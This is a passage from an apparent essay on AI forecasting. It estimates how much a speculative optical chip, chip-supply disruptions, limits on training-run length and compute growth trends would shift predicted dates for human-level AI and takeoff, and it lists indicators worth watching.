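The fifth question is the easiest to forget. It matters especially for someone who shares Kurzweil's view that a new technology always takes over from the old one, because on that view the trend already includes the next technology. Only a device that improves more than the trend predicts, or arrives sooner, should change the forecast.

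### A device that is three times as good

Suppose a start-up is developing an optical chip that does three-quarters of an AI system's work ten times as fast as the best ordinary chips of 2030, at the same price. By Amdahl's law, the whole system becomes about three times as fast. The forecaster gives the chip a 10% chance of reaching volume production by 2030 and judges that its speedup would come on top of the existing trend.

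A threefold gain is log₁₀(3) ≈ 0.48 orders of magnitude, so the expected gain is

0.10 × 0.48 ≈ 0.05 orders of magnitude

Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The device is therefore worth

0.048 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.07 years

which is about 25 days. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for the trend, and across that range the answer varies only from 22 to 29 days. The trend does depend somewhat on which models one counts. In an older analysis, Epoch AI found that including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowered recent growth to 3.3-fold a year, which would make the device worth 34 days.

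Progress in algorithms makes the effect even smaller. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, and the expected gain equals only 15 days of that growth.

An average of 25 days hides two very different outcomes. There is a 90% chance that nothing changes and a 10% chance that progress moves forward by about eight months. This has little effect on the median date but makes very early dates slightly more likely. For example, suppose the forecaster had given human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and a 25% chance by August 2032. If the device arrives early enough, the 2032 chance moves forward to 2031, so the overall chance for 2031 becomes

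0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 25% = 20.5%

A more extreme device, a hundred times as good but with only a 1% chance of arriving, has an expected gain of just 0.02 orders of magnitude, less than half that of the first device. But if it did arrive, it would be worth almost three years of growth. A government preparing for the fastest plausible takeoff should pay attention to it even though it hardly changes the average forecast.

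### When hardware deserves much more weight

The 25 days assume that budgets and chip supplies keep growing as they have. The same device is worth more if they don't:

| What sets the pace of compute | Growth a year | Value if the device arrives | Value at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend in training compute | 5-fold | 8 months | 25 days |
| World production of AI chips | 2.5-fold | 14 months | 6 weeks |
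| Better chips alone, with flat budgets | 1.49-fold | 33 months | over 3 months |

The second row could apply within a few years if leading developers' share of the world's AI chips keeps growing. In that case, the device would help only if the same factories could supply more computing power by making it, or if other factories could make it.

*Slowdown After 2028* describes the situation in the last row. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that after a slowdown, repeating this decade's growth in compute would take until about 2050. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same date. Better chips alone would need about 23 years to match the 10,000-fold growth since 2020, so growth that starts in 2029 would take until about 2052.

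If Whitfill, Snodin and Becker are also right that software progress depends on compute, AI progress would slow along with chip progress. Compute would grow at about a quarter of its current rate on a logarithmic scale, so a time horizon that now doubles every seven months would double about every 28 months. Better hardware would then be a main factor in when a takeoff began. A forecaster should weight the hardware argument in proportion to the probability of this scenario.

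Losing the supply of existing hardware can matter more than gaining a new kind. Suppose a war or an earthquake stopped the supply of AI chips for two years. Developers would still have the chips they had already bought, and their algorithms would continue to improve. If compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute provides about 59% of the growth in effective compute, so the interruption would delay AI by about fourteen months. If algorithms couldn't improve without more chips for experiments, the delay would be closer to two years.

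At a 10% chance, such an interruption shifts the forecast about three times as much as the optical chip does, in the opposite direction. Restarting production could take even longer if factories were destroyed. The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan therefore probably matters more to a forecast than new substrates do.

Hardware would also matter more if compute were a bottleneck during the takeoff. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, the optical chip would raise the limit on progress from two to six times today's pace. If labour can fully replace compute, the chip matters much less. The weight a forecaster gives to any hardware argument about the takeoff itself should therefore depend on how well they think labour can replace compute.

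### Signs that should change a forecast

For a new computing technology, the most useful early sign would be an independent test on a complete, recent language model, with the cost and energy of memory and data conversion included. Training a large model successfully would be stronger evidence than running one, because a device that can train models could also shorten the rounds of improvement. Record speeds on a single operation should change a forecast very little.

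Orders are better evidence than demonstrations. Given TSMC's lead time of at least two to three years, a chip that will be in volume production by 2030 should have a manufacturer and a large buyer by about the end of 2027. If the optical chip in the example had neither by then, the forecaster should cut the 10% to perhaps 2%. If a large cloud company had placed a firm order, 30% or 40% might be more reasonable. Even then, the device would be equivalent to only about three months of the current trend.

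For ordinary chips, the figure to watch is performance per dollar. It improves in jumps, so one flat year is only weak evidence of a slowdown. Two or three years of growth below 20% would be good evidence for Dettmers's view that GPUs have nearly stopped improving. Growth above about 70% for several years would suggest that a new technology, or AI's work on chip design, had made progress faster than the old trend.

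The amount of computing power can change even if the chips don't. If growth in AI chip sales slowed while the price of renting older chips rose, the cause would probably be limited supply, and new factories would become more valuable. If growth slowed while rents fell, weak demand or funding would be more likely. Kokotajlo is watching AI revenue as a sign of overall progress, and would expect AI sooner if it grew fourfold or more in 2026 and later if it doubled or less. Revenue also matters for hardware because it pays for the next data centres.

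Training time is also worth watching. Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. It expected developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. On a graph of training compute, that slowdown could be mistaken for a halt in chip improvement.

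The most informative evidence on whether hardware matters during a takeoff would come from a leading developer whose compute stayed nearly flat for a year. If AI did most of that developer's research and its models still improved as fast as before, a forecaster should put more weight on a software-driven explosion and less on chips. If progress slowed sharply despite millions of AIs doing the research, compute would probably be the bottleneck. Outsiders may be able to notice such a case, because Epoch AI began publishing estimates in September 2026 of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

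Delivery times would be the first sign of how fast the hardware loops run. If AI helped TSMC deliver a new process in two or three years instead of five to seven, new hardware could arrive during a takeoff lasting only a few years, and most current forecasts would be leaving out an important source of acceleration.
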